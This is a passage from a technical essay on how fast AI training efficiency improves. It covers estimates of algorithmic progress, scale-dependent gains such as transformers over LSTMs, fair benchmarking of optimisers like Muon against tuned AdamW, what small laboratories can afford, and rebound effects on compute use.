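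Retraining a decade of language models in this way would be expensive, so most researchers work from published models. They collect each model's compute, release date and quality, then try to separate the effects of compute and time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this for hundreds of models in 2024 and estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the study's authors, gives the study's central estimate as a threefold gain per year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times.

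The economist Parker Whitfill objects that the statistical model behind such estimates assumed everyone had equally good algorithms at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also had the best algorithms, the model would attribute to compute some of the gains that came from algorithms, and so understate algorithmic progress. It would overstate that progress if developers with little compute had the best algorithms. Epoch AI concedes that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

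*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The scale can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The paper's main result is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. Two other methods in the same study gave tenfold and twentyfold yearly declines.

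*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considers only models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any model before them. This method gives high but very noisy estimates of progress. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

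| Estimate | Models covered | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 1.6 if AlexNet had stopped earlier |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent language models | 6 | 2–50 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 around a best guess of 20 |

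The best recent evidence from inside a company suggests that algorithms are improving fast. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used modest training compute, which supports his claim about algorithms, although the estimates in the table only partially capture gains from reinforcement learning.

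The choice of metric also matters more than it used to. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement on capability tests did not speed up as much. A compute-equivalent gain measured in loss could therefore be much larger than one measured in capability.

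### Why the gain depends on the budget

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain estimated in 2024. One of them, Neil Thompson, had also worked on that estimate. The team varied one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

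Most changes gave gains of less than 2x. Newer activation functions (the non-linear steps between matrix multiplications) and newer ways of marking token positions helped a little. Common schedules for the step size worked almost equally well. Normalisation and the choice of optimiser mattered more.

The separate gains, including the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, multiply to a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes together, they measured a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying published speedups may therefore give an estimate nearly three times the real saving.

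The transformer's predecessor was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer's advantage in compute efficiency grew as the target loss got lower. Because text is partly unpredictable, neither network's loss can fall below a floor, which the team estimated at 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above that floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it.

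A short derivation explains the growth. Suppose the excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor, follows a power law for both methods. The old method uses compute C and the new one uses C′:

old method: excess loss = a · C^(−α)

new method: excess loss = a′ · C′^(−α′)

To find the compute-equivalent gain, set the two losses equal and solve for C′:

C′ = (a′/a)^(1/α′) · C^(α/α′)

gain = C / C′ = (a/a′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

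If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every budget. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with C, which makes the method a scale-dependent improvement.

The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the gain grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's budget. Each tenfold increase in that budget multiplies the gain by about 1.9. In terms of the transformer's budget, the exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39, and each tenfold increase multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

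With the fitted coefficients (a = 39.7 and a′ = 86.2), the transformer would save a factor of about 580 in compute for the 84-hour run from the earlier example and about 120,000 for the frontier-scale run, a factor about 200 times as large. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data used for the fits, and the second is only an illustration.

The other scale-dependent improvement is a better split of the compute budget between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers spend most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers attributed the 2020 recommendation partly to the small models it was based on.

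Correcting the 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens saves little at small budgets. For the 84-hour run, the 2020 rule gives about 1.6 billion parameters and 12 billion tokens, while the corrected rule gives 1 billion and 20 billion. By the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the 2020 rule gives 34 trillion parameters and 480 billion tokens, while the corrected rule gives 910 billion and 18 trillion, and the reduction is a factor of about 130. That saving is hypothetical, because nobody trained a model with so many parameters on so few tokens.

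Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. They arrived at a total gain of 3,360:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 split | 352 | 72% |
| Better split of parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

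They calculate each improvement's share using logarithms, because the logarithms of multiplied factors add up. The two scale-dependent improvements make up 88%. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and they suggest that better data, better tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens), many small innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the gap.

At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, by contrast, the measured gain is the same 7.9-fold as before. Multiplying it by other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts layers (2×), better data (3×) and tokenisers (1.6×) gives 76-fold. A small laboratory would therefore have gained less than a hundredfold from a decade of algorithmic progress, compared with the claimed 22,000-fold.

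The measured rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. For a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with increasing compute budgets, the compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even without any new invention. The gain over an ordinary dense transformer stays at 2, so that comparison shows no progress over time.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this distortion is small when a company compares its methods over short intervals. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and 3 × 10²⁵ in the next. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold, compared with 2.5-fold at the original budget. If company figures resemble this example, most of the reported progress doesn't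 come from the larger budget. The comparison with LSTMs is much more susceptible to the distortion, because compute grew by many orders of magnitude after the transformer appeared.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

These exponents come from networks with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older NVIDIA chip. By the rule of six, the largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Even the gain of 29 seems to rely on extending the LSTM's line, since the fit implies that an LSTM would need several times more compute than that to reach the same loss. The total of 3,360 extends the line five orders of magnitude further.

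A small error in a slope produces a very large error in the estimated gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They say the researchers behind the 2020 scaling advice got the exponents wrong by studying models that were too small, and the exponents Gundlach and colleagues use could be wrong for the same reason.

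The estimate is also in doubt because researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers at large scale and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's line steeper and shrink the gap. The 88% share from the two scale-dependent improvements is more reliable than the 3,360 figure, because those improvements remained the majority under every exponent the team tried.

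Scale dependence also can't easily explain the most recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have kept improving over a period when training compute grew little. Developers who stay at the same budget don't get the extra gains that come with a larger one, so they must have found savings elsewhere, most likely in better data.

### Better text or better networks

If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have trained a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Epoch AI finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two networks are. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured gain came from better training text, but he also saw signs that new optimisers, architectures and reinforcement learning were starting to contribute more.

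Patel and Han tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models with different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from Reddit-recommended web pages to UltraFineWeb, a set of pages that a program selected as most likely to improve a model. Because loss on different texts isn't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

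At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two savings would multiply to a factor of 44, but the joint improvement was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. In the transformer experiments, too, the combined saving was much smaller than the product of the separate savings.

The balance may well be different at the frontier. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful selection because they can't absorb much, whereas a large model needs so much text that strict filtering would leave too little. They also think the main value of many newer recipes is keeping very large runs stable, which can't be measured in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tuned little besides the step size, so the error bars understate the uncertainty in the recipes' factor.

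Another way to improve the text is to have a stronger model write it, or to train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT for 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. A laboratory that can't afford to train a large model can save compute this way only if somebody else has published one.

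### What a small budget buys now

Khandelwal and colleagues found that four A100s could train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in 18 days, instead of the 41 days it would take with default settings. That is 72 GPU-days, compared with the 192 that EleutherAI had used (64 GPUs for three days). Khandelwal's team excluded any method that changes the training recipe, so the reduction came entirely from software, memory management and newer hardware.

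Some of the methods, such as Flash Attention and a compiler that turns the program into faster GPU code, were improvements with no trade-off. Others save memory but slow training, such as recomputing intermediate results, dividing the optimiser's records among the GPUs, or moving part of the model to the computer's main memory. The freed memory sometimes allows a larger batch, which can more than make up for the lost time. The best combination of methods was on average 2.3 times faster than the median one, so choosing without testing can make training much slower. With more than one GPU, 9 of 20 pairings of a Pythia model with a set of GPUs failed under default settings, but all 20 worked with the right combination.

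The 18-day estimate, like the 41-day one, is an extrapolation, and it is probably too optimistic. Given the compute figure used earlier for this model, the chips would have to run at about 98% of their peak speed to finish in 18 days. At a more believable 60%, the run would take 29 days, which is still within reach of the better-equipped academics in the paper's survey. The paper estimates the hardware cost of one such run at about $800 on A100s and $600 on H100s, if the machine lasts five years.

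A much larger saving is possible when the training recipe and training text can change too. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) puts the original cost of training GPT-2 at $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's TPUv3 devices. With nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's short public program for training a small chatbot, training a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks took about three hours on eight H100s and cost $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

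Karpathy credits the saving to hardware, software, algorithms and data but doesn't divide it among them. Other figures allow a rough division. The first row below uses the 38% annual gain in performance per dollar that Cottier and colleagues assume when calculating depreciation.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More computation per dollar | 9.5 | 38% a year for seven years |
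| Better text and training recipes | 15 | Patel and Han, 2019–2025 |
| Better code, later recipe changes and errors in the rows above | 4 | What remains of 600 |

The middle row comes from different tests and a somewhat smaller budget, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, algorithms in the narrow sense evidently account for a modest part of the 600. The record had fallen further by March 2026, to 2.02 hours. The largest drop, from 2.76 hours, came with a change of dataset.

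The NanoGPT speedrun, from which nanochat borrowed many of its methods, is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In one version, contestants may change only the optimiser, its schedules, the starting values and some other settings, and the entry that needs the fewest training steps wins. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set AI agents to work on this version, and they cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

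That 2% improvement took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200s, a successor to the H100. At the H100 rental price used earlier, the search would have cost $41,000, almost as much as training the original GPT-2. Anyone can now copy the result without paying for the search again.

### Which savings reach poorer laboratories

The clearest benefit is that a fixed level of quality soon becomes affordable. Four A100s, the typical academic set-up, could complete the $73 run in about 19 hours at the same utilisation, so a student could train a GPT-2-level model more than 30 times in a month. The code and training text are public. This widens access for research that needs a competent small model rather than the latest large one.

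Better algorithms do less for a laboratory that wants to approach the frontier. A frontier-scale run uses about 77,000 times as much compute as four A100s provide in a month. If the fitted exponents held at that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers would have cut the compute needed by a factor about 80 times as large for the frontier run as for the four A100s. The gap between the two, measured in the compute an LSTM would need to match their results, would then be a factor of about 6 million. The exact figure is unreliable, but any improvement with a steeper scaling slope widens the gap measured this way.

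Scale dependence also makes good ideas harder to recognise, because a method that is better at large budgets might look worse than the old one in a small test. The fitted lines for the LSTM and the transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, and below that budget the LSTM would perform better. Karpathy found that many improvements carried over from small nanochat models to larger ones, but some settings did not, and he advises checking them at the intended size.

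In that case the threshold is easy to reach, because a single GPU performs 10¹³ FLOP in a fraction of a second. The better split between parameters and text would have been harder to find, because by the formula above it saves a factor of about 2 at the budget of a month on four A100s, and finding it takes many runs, each with only a share of that budget. A small laboratory can improve its chances by training each method at several sizes and comparing the slopes, as Gundlach and colleagues did, rather than reporting the speedup at one size. Someone with a larger computer still has to test whether the slopes hold at larger sizes.

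## Whether published speedups survive fair tests

A method that speeds up training in a paper may save much less time in another laboratory, even at the same model size. Sometimes the method removes operations that took hardly any time. More often, its developers set it up more carefully than the old method they compared it with.

### Why fewer FLOP can take longer

In the A100 test mentioned earlier, Bartoldson and colleagues found that factorising the layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, can slow it down despite cutting its FLOP. Factorising replaced each of the network's large matrices with the product of two thinner ones. The researchers didn't hold accuracy constant, so the experiment compares only speed.

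The A100's specifications explain the result. It can perform 156 trillion multiply-adds a second but move only 1.56 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it must do about 100 multiply-adds per byte moved. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds and moves 3n² numbers (two matrices in and one out), which is 6n² bytes at 16 bits per number. That gives n/6 multiply-adds per byte, so memory bandwidth limits the speed for matrices smaller than about 600 × 600.

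Factorising one of these matrices into an n × n/4 matrix and an n/4 × n matrix halves the arithmetic, to n³/2 multiply-adds. But the program now also writes an intermediate result to memory and reads it back, so the traffic is still 3n² numbers. If memory is the bottleneck, halving the arithmetic saves no time, and starting two operations instead of one adds some. Bartoldson's team found that time did rise in proportion to FLOP for matrices of about 4,096 × 4,096 and larger, so factorising may work better in large language models.

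The total size of every operation's inputs and outputs correctly ranked the ResNet-50 variants by speed, including the one without normalisation layers, but even that measure was too inaccurate to replace measured running time.

The bottleneck may also lie outside the GPU. In one test, ResNet-18 trained hardly any faster than the much deeper ResNet-34 because the software that loads and prepares the images couldn't keep up. On such a machine, a method that reduces the network's arithmetic saves almost no time.

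### Short runs and interrupted runs

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a range of published speedup methods and plotted accuracy against training time. All but one of the methods had been part of the winning entry in a 2022 speed contest. Yet simply training for fewer epochs (passes through the data) gave a better trade-off between time and accuracy than nearly all of them. Selective-Backprop, which skips the backward pass for low-loss examples, made training slower with some settings.

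Training for fewer epochs worked this well only when the run completed its learning-rate schedule. The learning rate is the step size, and most schedules shrink it almost to zero by the end of the run. Large steps early on move the parameters quickly but keep them bouncing around a good solution, and the small steps at the end let them settle.

Suppose a standard run takes 10 hours to complete 100,000 iterations, and a new method completes the same number in 5 hours with the same final accuracy. The new method appears to be twice as fast, and its developers support this by showing that the standard run was much less accurate after 5 hours. But under the common cosine schedule, the standard run's step size was still half its peak at that point. A standard run planned for 50,000 iterations would also finish in 5 hours, including its final small steps, and might be almost as accurate as the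 new method. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of unfair comparison in the original papers on four of the six methods it retested.

Combining methods worked much better than using any one of them. A new paper can therefore mislead by starting from a recipe that already includes several speedups and crediting the result to its own addition. The best combination also depends on the length of the run. Two of the combined recipes differed only in their regularisation methods, which lowered accuracy in short runs and raised it in long ones.

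The test covered only one network on one dataset. Bartoldson's team cautions that the individual methods may still be useful, since another model, dataset or choice of settings could change the ranking. The test does show that a shorter full run is a surprisingly strong baseline that needs little compute.

### Six methods at equal time

Kaddour and colleagues compared six methods with a standard recipe, giving each the same budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on one GPU. They trained two language models, T5-Base and a version of BERT with 120 million parameters, and fitted every schedule to the budget. They tuned each method's settings and repeated the runs with three random seeds, which determine things like the starting parameters. To compare runs on different machines, they multiplied the number of iterations by the time per iteration on one reference machine.

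The table shows average scores on language tests after fine-tuning. The team tested the two methods that select training examples only on BERT.

| Method | BERT, 24 hours | T5, 6 hours | T5, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 78.3 | 34.2 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 79.4 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 78.6 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Selective-Backprop | 77.9 | not tested | not tested |
| RHO loss | 77.8 | not tested | not tested |
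| Lion | 71.4 | 20.8 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 72.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking trains a shallow network first, then copies its layers to make a deeper one. On T5, it reached a score in 6 hours that the standard recipe hadn't reached after 12, so it did save time at that level of quality. But another 18 hours of training didn't improve the score, and the standard recipe overtook it. On BERT, layer stacking led by 1.1 points, which is no larger than the standard deviation of the standard recipe's three runs, and on a second, harder set of tests it led by only 0.1.

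RHO loss is meant to pick examples that are difficult but worth learning. Choosing them made training take about 5.3 times as long. Even when that time wasn't counted, RHO loss gave a slightly better validation loss but a lower test score than the standard recipe.

Sophia's developers claimed their optimiser was twice as fast as AdamW. On BERT, Sophia and another optimiser, Lion, both scored at least five points below AdamW, which reached 77.9 in the same number format. These tests cover only small networks trained for a day at most, so both optimisers may do better in larger models, but that scale is close to what many academics can afford.

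### The AlgoPerf competition

AlgoPerf is an open competition in which entrants may change the training algorithm but not the network or the hardware. Each entry's score depends on how quickly it reaches a fixed level of quality on several tasks, such as translation, speech recognition and reconstructing MRI scans. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 18 entries from the first round.

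One set of rules let each entry try five settings per task and counted the time of the fastest. The organisers repeated this five times with different seeds and took the median. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, was on average 28% faster than a tuned version of NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. The other set of rules counted any time spent on tuning. Under those rules, only Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no planned learning-rate schedule, was faster than the baseline, by 8%.

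These gains are much smaller than the twofold or greater speedups in many papers, but they are better supported because rivals had a strong incentive to tune their own entries well. However, they are averages, and Distributed Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two of eight tasks. On translation, it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry.

Differences in low-level code could easily have distorted the results. Entrants used two programming frameworks, PyTorch and JAX, and the organisers found that the speed gap between them could reach 60% without careful engineering, twice the winner's advantage. The organisers spent much of their effort making the two versions of each task equivalent.

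Testing this carefully takes a lot of compute. Scoring the whole competition took about 49,240 hours on servers with eight V100s, or 394,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory with four V100s would need about 11 years to do the same.

A second round had 13 entries, each of which had to use a single configuration for all nine tasks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schedule-Free AdamW won again, although it reached the target on only six tasks. A version of it in the other framework came fifth.

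The second-placed entry nominally used AdEMAMix, an optimiser that adds a long-term memory of past gradients to AdamW. The entry phased this memory in over 500,000 steps, but no task lasted much beyond 113,000, so the memory was barely used and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that made substantial use of the memory came twelfth, although it was very fast on the language-modelling task.

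### How tuning shrinks a speedup

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested how much of the claimed advantage of new optimisers comes from poor tuning of AdamW. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on about 20 to 160 tokens per parameter.

For each optimiser, the team changed one setting at a time and kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, until no further change helped. This took too much compute for the largest models, so they fitted formulas that predict good settings from the model's size and the amount of training text. In a test with AdamW on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the predicted settings were almost as good as those from a full search.

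They measured speedup in tokens. For each model size, they fitted AdamW's loss to a curve:

loss = α · D^(−B) + β

D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are fitted constants. If a new optimiser reaches some loss with D_new tokens, the curve gives D_AdamW, the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speedup is D_AdamW / D_new.

Several earlier papers took their AdamW settings from GPT-3's training recipe. For a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the peak learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Copying AdamW's settings to a new optimiser isn't fair either. Lion worked best with a weight decay (the slight shrinking of parameters at each step) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

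No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a tuned AdamW. The best, including Muon, treat each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting every number separately. Their speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon no longer improved the average score on other tests (66.98%, against 67.15% for AdamW).

The 84-hour run from the earlier cost example can illustrate how a claimed 2x speedup shrinks to 1.1x. Suppose that run used AdamW with a poor learning rate, and a new optimiser reaches the same loss in half as many steps.

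| Comparison | AdamW | New optimiser | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW with a poor learning rate | 84 hours | 42 hours | 2.0 |
| AdamW with a tuned learning rate | 46.2 hours | 42 hours | 1.1 |
| The same, if the new optimiser's steps take 5% longer | 46.2 hours | 44.1 hours | 1.05 |
| The same, if they take 10% longer | 46.2 hours | 46.2 hours | 1.0 |

Nearly all of the apparent gain came from the learning rate, which AdamW users could have changed without using more compute. The last two rows matter because Wen and colleagues measured speedup in tokens rather than hours. They cite evidence that an efficient implementation keeps the extra time per step for such optimisers below 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel most of a 1.1-times speedup.

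Careful tests can still disagree. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also tuned each method, but found that AdEMAMix and another AdamW variant, Mars, did better than Muon. Wen's team attributes this largely to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and Mars are good at averaging out noise. A laboratory with a few GPUs may prefer small batches, and Semenov's ranking could then be more useful.

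### Muon in larger models

Large developers have adopted Muon despite these doubts. DeepSeek used it for V4, and NVIDIA says two other leading open models, Kimi K2 and GLM-5, were also trained with it. Companies that spend millions on a run have good reason to test an optimiser first, but we can't tell from their choice how much it saved them.

Published estimates vary widely. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues, who worked on the Kimi models, that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the FLOP, a speedup of about 1.9 times. Wen's team notes that Liu's team tested only about 20 tokens per parameter. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes the decline that Wen's team found and puts the speedup at about 1.4 times across model sizes, provided that developers adjust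 both the learning rate and the weight decay correctly as the model grows.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that Muon reached a fixed loss with 1.55 times less compute, with a confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63. The fitted exponents for Muon and AdamW were nearly identical. If that holds at larger budgets, Muon reduces compute by about the same factor at every scale.

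Wen's team had extrapolated its results to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at that size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence against that forecast. The NVIDIA team trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion, on trillions of tokens. Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, consistently outperformed AdamW. Their advantage was clearest with very large batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse.

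The comparison is imperfect because Khona and colleagues transferred learning rates between optimisers by matching the size of the updates, and Wen's results suggest that a separate search for each optimiser would be safer. Even so, a gain in training compute efficiency of roughly 1.1 to 1.6 times looks more likely than no gain or a twofold one.

Whether this saves time depends heavily on the batch size. Muon processes each matrix of parameters with a series of matrix multiplications, usually in five rounds of three. For an n × n matrix, each multiplication takes 2n³ FLOP, so the five rounds take 30n³. By the rule of six, training the same matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B. The extra work, as a share of the rest, is therefore

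30n³ / 6n²B = 5n / B

That is 0.5% for a dense model 4,096 wide with 4 million tokens per batch, and 47% for a model 384 wide with 4,096 tokens per batch.

The second case matches an experiment in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used one A100 and the standard public code to train two language models, with 18 million and 34 million parameters, and two small image classifiers. With the same amount of data, Muon gave a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired runs. With the same training time, Muon was still ahead on images, but AdamW was 3% to 7% better on language, measured by the average loss over the run. AdamW's updates took 6% to 9% of the training time and Muon's took 56% to 70%, though faster code would reduce Muon's share.

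Inefficient code can also make Muon's updates slow on large models. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested Muon on image-generating models with 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its advantage per step at every size, but each step took longer, which cancelled some or all of the gain. In AlgoPerf, the better of two Muon entries divided the matrices among the GPUs instead of having every GPU repeat the same work.

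Muon is also harder to set up. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 configurations each for Muon and NAdamW in the second round of AlgoPerf. They scored speed as the time budget divided by the time needed, averaged over the tasks. With the best configuration for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51, but with one configuration for all tasks, Muon fell to 0.93 and NAdamW to 0.99.

The same tuning problem affects claims about improved versions of Muon. One variant changes how weight decay is scaled, and *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) finds that about 90% of its reported gain disappears in small models once ordinary Muon is tuned just as carefully. The share that remains grows with model size, from 10% to 21% over an eightfold range, so a test on small models alone would have understated it.

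A lower pretraining loss may not lead to a better model after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. If a model is meant to be fine-tuned, it is therefore better to compare optimizers after fine-tuning.

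### What a small laboratory should check

A researcher can start with a check that takes a few minutes, timing about a hundred iterations of the old and new methods on the laboratory's GPUs with the batch size they intend to use. If the new method takes longer per iteration, it has to need few enough iterations to make up for the extra time. If it should be faster per iteration but isn't, the bottleneck is probably memory or data loading.

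A fair test also tunes the old method as much as the new one, especially its learning rate. Trying several configurations matters especially for Muon. When Akhtar and colleagues simulated a researcher who tries one configuration at random from their list, the expected result was 13.7% worse than the best available for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With ten tries, both figures fell below 1%. A group that can try only one configuration should probably stay with AdamW.

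The baseline should also include a shorter run of the old method with its full schedule. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend measuring at least three points on the quality-versus-time curve, ideally for three combinations of network and dataset. They also advise repeating runs with several seeds and reporting the spread, because a one-point difference between two single runs may be due to chance.

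Such tests take compute, which the laboratory should compare with the expected saving. A group with four A100s would need about 2.8 days per run to train the 1-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. It could first compare two optimisers on a 300-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens, at about 6 hours per run. Trying ten configurations of each optimiser, then repeating the best of each with three more seeds, would take 26 runs, or six and a half days. One full-size run of each, to check that the result carries over, would bring the total to about 12 days.

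A speedup of 1.1 saves this group a quarter of a day per full-size run, so it would need about 47 runs to recover the time spent on the test. With a speedup of 1.4, it would need 15. The group can complete only about ten full-size runs a month, so it would often do better to copy well-tested settings from a public recipe for a similar model. The ten runs that tune AdamW are the most likely to be worthwhile, since in Wen's example a better learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

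## What becomes of the compute that is saved

A laboratory that finishes a training run in half the time can leave its GPUs idle for the other half or start another run. The environmental case for better algorithms depends on which it does. Critics expect it to start another run, probably a larger one.

### Why a saving can disappear

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because they made coal power worth buying for more purposes. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him as calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate the economical use of fuel with lower consumption.

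Economists now call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound effect. If the extra use is larger than the saving, total consumption rises, and they call this backfire. According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), Jevons and several later economists thought backfire was inevitable, while others deny that it happens.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply the idea to AI. They reject the forecast by Patterson and colleagues that the footprint of training will level off and then shrink as models, chips and data centres improve. They argue that a more efficient model doesn't necessarily lower total consumption and could quite plausibly raise it.

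Efficiency gains can cause several kinds of rebound. In a direct rebound, people buy more of the product that has become cheaper, as when a company trains more models because each costs less. In an indirect rebound, they spend the money they saved on something else that uses resources. An economy-wide rebound changes what other industries produce. Some of these effects can help the environment, as when AI companies' contracts for clean power help finance wind and solar farms that also supply other customers.

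As evidence of a direct rebound, Luccioni and colleagues cite NVIDIA's shipment of 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though its chips had become more efficient. They also cite Google's report that its emissions had risen 48% since 2019, mainly because its data centres used more energy. In its 2024 environmental report, quoted in *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), Google says that better-optimised models reduce training energy by a factor of up to 100. But the GPU and emissions figures cover much more than training, and neither shows what would have happened without the efficiency gains.

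Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that similar warnings have been wrong before. During the dot-com boom, people forecast a surge in computing's energy use that never came, partly because data centres became much more efficient. They argue that AI won't necessarily follow the same path.

There are good reasons to expect a large rebound in training. A company can nearly always use a better model, especially if its competitors are training one, whereas a household needs only so much heat. Researchers also rarely run out of experiments. Scale-dependent improvements encourage larger training runs because they save the most at the largest compute budgets. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times, developers would probably put the gains into deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

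### When use rises and when it falls

Suppose a company has many possible training projects, each needing a million GPU-hours that cost about $3 million to rent. Twenty of them are worth more than that, so the company uses 20 million GPU-hours. A new algorithm then halves the compute each project needs. If the lower cost makes 30 projects worthwhile, the company uses 15 million GPU-hours, a quarter less than before. If it makes 50 worthwhile, the company uses 25 million, a quarter more. Use stays the same if the number of projects doubles to 40.

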